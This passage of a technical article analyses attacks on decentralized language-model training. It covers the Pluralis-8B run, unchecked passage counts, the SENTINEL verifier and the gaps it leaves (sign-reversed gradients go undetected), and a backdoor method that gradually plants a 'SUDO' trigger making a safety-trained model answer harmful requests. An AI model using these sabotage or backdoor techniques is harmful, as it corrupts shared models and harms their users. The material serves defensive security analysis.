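| Freedom to change the method | considerable | almost complete | none |
| One attacker can set | about a twentieth of each average | every weight, after a win | part of one stage |

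IOTA was due to go live on June 2, 2025. It appears to be the open run that Cruz says collapsed almost immediately. If so, its payment rules and checks were barely tested with strangers.

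## Pluralis-8B: contributors who each hold one part of the model

A run called Pluralis-8B gives better evidence of how strangers can train a model in a pipeline. The company Pluralis Research kept it open to outsiders for about five weeks in 2026. Each outside machine held four of the model's 32 layers. Krum, Gauntlet and most of the other defences so far compare or score updates to a whole model, but no contributor to a pipeline produces such an update.

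### How one false result spreads

Suppose a model has three stages, each of which multiplies its input by one weight. Ana holds the first weight, which is 2, Chloe the second, which is 3, and Ben the third, which is 1. An input of 1 becomes 2 after Ana's stage and 6 after Chloe's, and Ben's stage outputs 6, while the right answer is 5. Gradients then travel back through the stages, and with a learning rate of 0.01 each contributor lowers their weight slightly. On the next pass the output is 5.52, and the loss, half the squared error, has fallen from 0.5 to 0.13.

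Now suppose Chloe sends −6 instead of 6. Ben multiplies it by 1 and gets −6, which is 11 below the right answer. He then calculates a gradient of 66 for his weight instead of 6, and Ana's gradient becomes −33 instead of 3. Ana and Ben both follow the instructions exactly, and both make the model worse. Even if Chloe is honest on the next pass, the output is 2.38 and the loss is 3.4.

Ben's update looks the most suspicious, although he did nothing wrong. The operator can't directly compare Chloe's activations with those of other machines in her stage, because each machine handles different text. Taking a median doesn't work either, because the median of activations for a recipe and a tax form is useless to the next stage. Copies of the same stage average their weights, and a robust rule there could catch a machine that tampers with its own weights, but the false activations would already have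 distorted other people's training.

*Exploring the Robustness of Decentralized Training for Large Language Models* (2023) describes sabotage of this kind, in which one stage flips the sign of its activations, as Chloe did, or sends back random numbers in place of gradients. Having a second contributor repeat all the work would expose this but, as with Verde, would leave at most half the machines for training.

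### The run

Avraham and colleagues describe Pluralis-8B and Agora, the software behind it. The model has 8.6 billion weights and trained on 500 billion tokens over 40 days, from 14 May to 23 June 2026. A total of 176 outside operators contributed 330 machines. About 60 machines took part at any one time. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, counting repeat visits by the same machine.

Sending activations between homes normally takes too long. The activations for one passage of 4,096 tokens come to 671 megabits, which take more than three seconds to send over a 200-megabit-per-second connection. Agora builds the model so that each stage passes on only about 51 numbers per token instead of 5,120.

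Programs called trainers, which hold no weights and need no graphics card, direct the work. A trainer sends a passage to one machine in the first stage, collects the activations, forwards them to a machine in the next stage and so on, then returns the gradients along the same route. Every activation and gradient therefore passes through a trainer. Outsiders could join only the five middle stages, so Pluralis presumably ran the trainers itself.

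The company ran the first 5,000 of the 60,000 steps entirely on its own machines. After that, it ran the first and last stages alone and kept four of its machines in each middle stage, where outsiders added about 12 more per stage. If its machines in the middle stages were as fast as those in the first and last stages, outsiders provided about 44 percent of the computing power.

The training loss ended at 2.41. It had stayed close to the loss of a comparison run on a conventional cluster, which used the same compression but stopped after 27,000 steps. Around step 40,000, many contributors left at once, possibly because of a network or provider failure, and the loss recovered within a few thousand steps.

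### Getting past the Authorizer

The Authorizer, which decided which machines could join, had four kinds of check, and the operator can switch each on separately.

| Check | What the Authorizer tests | What an attacker could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | the machine has enough memory and a fast enough connection | send false results from a good machine |
| Integrity | the machine runs Pluralis's software, unmodified | fake the evidence, if the check allows it |
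| Reachability | the machines it must work with can connect to it | cheat while staying connected |
| Accountability | the contributor signs in, so Pluralis can ban the account | return under another account |

The integrity check matters most, because someone running the genuine software can't easily falsify activations. Avraham and colleagues don't explain how the check works, but say that Pluralis had no privileged access to contributors' machines and could not directly confirm that a machine was doing its work. If the check relies on what the machine reports, such as a hash of the installed program, a contributor could report the right hash while running something else. A home computer with a gaming card usually has no check as strong as Android's on phones.

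It is also unclear how well the accounts protected against fake identities. Avraham and colleagues don't say what a contributor had to provide to open an account, and they describe no limit on machines per account. The hardware requirement would have made each extra identity more expensive, unless the attacker could also fake the hardware test.

After admission, machines in the same stage contact each other directly, so each needs to check that the other was admitted. The Authorizer gives each admitted machine a signed credential containing its identity, its public key and an expiry time. When two machines connect, each checks the Authorizer's signature on the other's credential. Each also signs its opening messages with the private key that matches its credential, so a stolen credential is useless without that key. Credentials expire quickly, and Pluralis can remove a contributor by refusing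 to renew one. This keeps out people who try to bypass the Authorizer, but it doesn't stop an attacker who passed the Authorizer's checks and so has a valid credential.

The stage leaves a newcomer's weights out of its averages at first, because the copy the newcomer downloads is already out of date. For the first 400 steps, the newcomer only receives these averages. The stage averages 5 percent of its weights every 20 steps, so 400 steps cover all of them once. The newcomer then processes real text for another 100 steps, still without affecting the averages. At about 50 seconds a step, the warm-up takes roughly seven hours.

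Avraham and colleagues designed the warm-up for stability, but it is a weak defence against sabotage. During its last 100 steps, the newcomer already sends activations and gradients to the rest of the pipeline, which is all Chloe needed in the example.

Pluralis's machines also calculated every average. Contributors sent their weights and received the result, so none of them could falsify an average or ruin it by disconnecting halfway. Because the company ran the last stage, no contributor could misreport the loss.

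### How open was it?

The run was permissionless in the usual sense that nobody at Pluralis had to approve each contributor. Anyone could apply with a suitable graphics card, at least 24 gigabytes of graphics memory and 80 gigabytes of ordinary memory. Pluralis accepted only consumer cards and one data-centre model, the L40S, to show that the system didn't depend on data-centre hardware.

Software at 612 internet addresses sent 3.3 million requests to join, and 404 of those addresses never got in, mostly because the run was full. The median wait for the rest was 5.8 hours.

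One company also controlled admission throughout. It could change the requirements during the run and exclude anyone, and it assigned each machine to a stage. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that the run "was not decentralized and required specific Pluralis nodes". They aim to build a network without a central operator in later versions.

### What nobody checked

Each machine's weights count towards the average in proportion to the number of passages it has processed since the previous average, and the machine counts these itself. A middle stage with 16 machines processes 40,960 passages between averages, or 2,560 per machine. If Chloe ran altered software that reported 1,000,000 passages, her weights would make up 96 percent of the average.

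Avraham and colleagues describe no check on these counts. The monitoring program they describe accepts progress reports only from authorised trainers and verifies their signatures, but those reports cover the loss and the batches each trainer has handled. The trainers know how many passages they sent to each machine, so Pluralis could have compared those numbers with the counts.

Even with honest counts, Chloe could send weights far outside the normal range, like her −126 in the one-weight example. The company's machines receive each contributor's weights separately, so they could apply a trimmed mean, but the published method has no such rule.

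Other safeguards run on the contributor's own machine. The software scales down large gradients, and it shuts down if it finds invalid numbers or misses two of three averaging rounds. These rules work well for faulty machines, but an attacker can remove them by altering the software.

Pluralis could also have sent the same passage to two machines in a stage and compared their activations. The comparison would have been easier in Node0, the company's earlier run, where machines in the same stage exchanged compressed gradients at every step and so held the same weights. Agora's machines train separately between rounds of averaging, so that nobody has to wait for a slow connection, and their weights become different. Two honest machines therefore produce different activations for the same text, and a comparison would have to allow for some difference.

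There is almost no record of hostile behaviour in the run. Avraham and colleagues list "an outdated or modified client" among several minor reasons for rejection, which together accounted for less than 0.5 percent of rejected requests. They don't say how many of those contributors had modified the software, or why. Since nobody tested whether activations and weights were correct, the lack of recorded hostile behaviour is weak evidence that everyone was honest.

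### SENTINEL: comparing activations with a running average

Researchers at Pluralis have also designed SENTINEL, a check for false activations and gradients. It puts a trusted program, called a verifier, between stages, where Agora's trainers already are. The verifier can't determine whether an activation is correct without repeating the stage's computation, so it tests whether the activation resembles what the stage usually produces.

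For each stage, the verifier keeps a running average of the activations, weighting the previous average at 90 percent and the latest values across the stage at 10 percent. For gradients, the weights are 80 and 20 percent. Suppose the running average for an activation is (2, −1, 3, 1). An honest contributor sends (1.8, −1.2, 3.3, 0.7), which differs from it by an average of 0.25 per number. If Chloe reverses every sign in that activation, the average difference is 3.5.

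SENTINEL uses three more measures. It counts how many of the activation's signs differ from the average's (none for the honest activation, all four for Chloe's). It also compares the activation and the average after rescaling both to the same mean and spread, and compares how their values are distributed. The verifier flags a contributor who fails any one measure.

The verifier sets the limits from the deviations it accepted over the past 100 steps. It finds their median and the gap between their 25th and 75th percentiles, and initially flags anything at least 1.5 gaps from the median. If the median is 0.25 and the percentiles are 0.22 and 0.28, the gap is 0.06 and the accepted range is 0.16 to 0.34. The verifier then widens or narrows the range to keep false alarms below a chosen rate, such as 1 percent. It also flags deviations that are too small, so a contributor can't pass by sending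 back the average.

Five violations lead to a ban, as does a single deviation 100 times over the limit. The verifier cancels one violation after 100 clean steps in a row, so someone who cheated once every 101 steps would never reach five, although the verifier could still flag each false result.

The verifier also has to avoid flagging people like Ben. When it flags an activation, it signals verifiers later in the pipeline to ignore oddities in that batch. During the backward pass, it replaces the affected gradients with the stored average. Ana would then receive an ordinary gradient instead of −33.

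### Attacks caught and missed

The main tests trained a model with 600 million weights on 128 workers, arranged as 16 stages with eight copies each. Two of the eight workers in a stage were malicious, and only a quarter of the attackers were active at once. Verification began after 1,000 steps with only honest workers, and training stopped at step 5,000. The table shows some of the results. A loss of about 3.82 is normal for this model at step 5,000.

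| What the attackers sent | Attackers caught | Loss with SENTINEL | Loss without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros as activations | 100% | 3.809 | 11.761 |
| Activations from 100 steps earlier | 100% | 3.841 | 7.675 |
| Activations with noise inside the normal range | 100% | 3.826 | 7.682 |
| Random numbers as gradients | 100% | 3.818 | 9.595 |
| Gradients with noise inside the normal range | 79% | 3.943 | 4.176 |
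| Gradients with every sign reversed | 0% | 3.893 | 3.893 |
| Gradients with 1% of signs reversed | 0% | 3.990 | 3.982 |

SENTINEL stopped the attacks that would have wrecked the model, including those by free-riders who send zeros or old results to save computing. It missed the reversed gradients completely, probably because honest gradients scatter around an average close to zero, so a gradient and its exact opposite are about equally far from that average.

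*SENTINEL* reports that undetected attacks do little harm, and supports this with a proof that ties the possible damage to the detection limits. The harm is small only compared with a collapsed run. A loss of 3.99 instead of 3.82 means the model gives the right next token about 16 percent less probability on average. In Teutonic, a lead of 0.0015 was enough to win.

In another test, three of every eight workers in the attacked stages were malicious. They used different attacks and all started at the same time. SENTINEL detected 92 percent of them, and 84 percent of the workers it flagged were malicious. Those percentages are consistent with 36 of 39 attackers detected and seven honest workers flagged. The loss was 3.831, almost normal.

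Results were less consistent on larger models. On a model with 1.2 billion weights, SENTINEL caught no attackers who added random noise to their activations, though the loss barely changed. It caught everyone who sent old activations, but more than 60 percent of the workers it flagged in that test were honest. On the largest model, with 4 billion weights and 176 workers, it caught 69 percent of the attackers, and the loss was 3.714, compared with 3.668 without an attack.

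The researchers also tried attackers who knew the method, kept their own running average and drifted slowly towards a chosen target. SENTINEL caught all of them. The test is useful but covers only one strategy, and the researchers acknowledge that the method may not work against every kind of attacker. Coordination also makes detection harder, and false accusations rose sharply once more than about 60 percent of the attackers acted together.

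### Who the verifiers are

Verifiers need only ordinary processors. In the paper's example, a verifier costs about 15 cents an hour, compared with $1.21 for a worker with a graphics card. Since a pipeline like Agora's needs trainers anyway, verification adds little to the total cost. But the operator has to run the verifiers, because volunteers might lie, and the researchers leave the problem of preventing that to future work.

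SENTINEL also assumes that the first and last stages are honest and that attackers are a minority in each stage between them. If it flags more than half of the participants in a stage at once, it attributes this to a change in the training itself and removes the flags.

Pluralis-8B's mix of company and outside machines would have made it harder for attackers to hold half a stage. With four company machines among a stage's 16, they would have needed eight of the 12 outside places. If 20 of the 60 contributors had been attackers and the Authorizer had placed them at random, they would have had about a 5 percent chance of holding half of at least one stage. But the Authorizer sends newcomers to stages that are short of machines, so an attacker might be able to time its entries to join a particular stage.

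Avraham and colleagues don't mention SENTINEL or any similar check on activations, so the public run apparently didn't use one. SENTINEL wouldn't have detected a contributor who exaggerated its passage count anyway, because it only checks what is sent between stages and leaves the averaging of weights to other defences.

### A backdoor from one stage

Sabotage by a single stage tends to show in the loss, but Ersoy and colleagues showed that a contributor who controls one middle stage can also plant a backdoor without noticeably changing it. They split Llama-3.2 1B Instruct, a small model that already has safety training, into four stages of four layers each. Four machines then fine-tuned it on financial questions and answers, with the attacker holding the second stage. The attacker's goal was to make the model answer harmful requests whenever the prompt ended with "SUDO".

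The attacker prepares most of the attack beforehand. It downloads the same base model, freezes every layer outside its own stage, and trains that stage to answer harmful requests with the trigger and refuse them without it. It then subtracts the original weights from the new ones, so a weight that went from 0.50 to 0.80 gives a difference of 0.30.

During the shared fine-tuning, the attacker trains its stage normally but also adds a tenth of the difference every 25 steps (0.03 for that weight). After ten additions, the whole difference is in the model. No one averages the stage with other copies, so the attacker doesn't need the large multiplier used in the model-replacement attack.

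Another language model judged 80 percent of the fine-tuned model's responses to harmful requests to be safe without the attack, and 6 percent with the backdoor and the trigger. After Ersoy and colleagues gave the backdoored model more safety training, the trigger still worked on more than 60 percent of harmful requests. When the attacker had instead added the whole difference at the start, the same safety training removed the backdoor. A backdoor added gradually may survive better because the rest of the model adapts to the change as it trains, though the experiment doesn't establish that.

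This is one experiment on a small model, and Ersoy and colleagues tested no defences during the fine-tuning. They assume the attacker has the base model and knows which layers are in its stage. An attacker who doesn't know the split could prepare a separate difference for each possible stage.

This attack would have been much harder against Pluralis-8B. The attacker needs a complete copy of the model to prepare the difference, and contributors to that run received only their own stage. Even someone with a machine in all five middle stages would have lacked the first and last stages. The model also started from random weights, so it had no refusals to remove.

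Averaging would also have diluted the attack. If one of 16 copies adds a change to its weights, the average moves by a sixteenth of that change. Even if honest training undid none of the small additions, the attacker would need about 160 of them instead of ten, unless it also exaggerated its passage count. The attack is a more realistic threat to a group that fine-tunes a published model in a pipeline with one machine per stage.

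SENTINEL probably wouldn't catch it there. The paper puts backdoors outside its scope, and the verifier would see suspicious activations only if the trigger appeared in the training text. The changes are also gradual enough for the running average to follow them. With one machine per stage, that average would come entirely from the attacker's activations. Repeating the stage's training from the same inputs, as Verde does for a whole model, should expose the added weights, because they are not part of the assigned computation.
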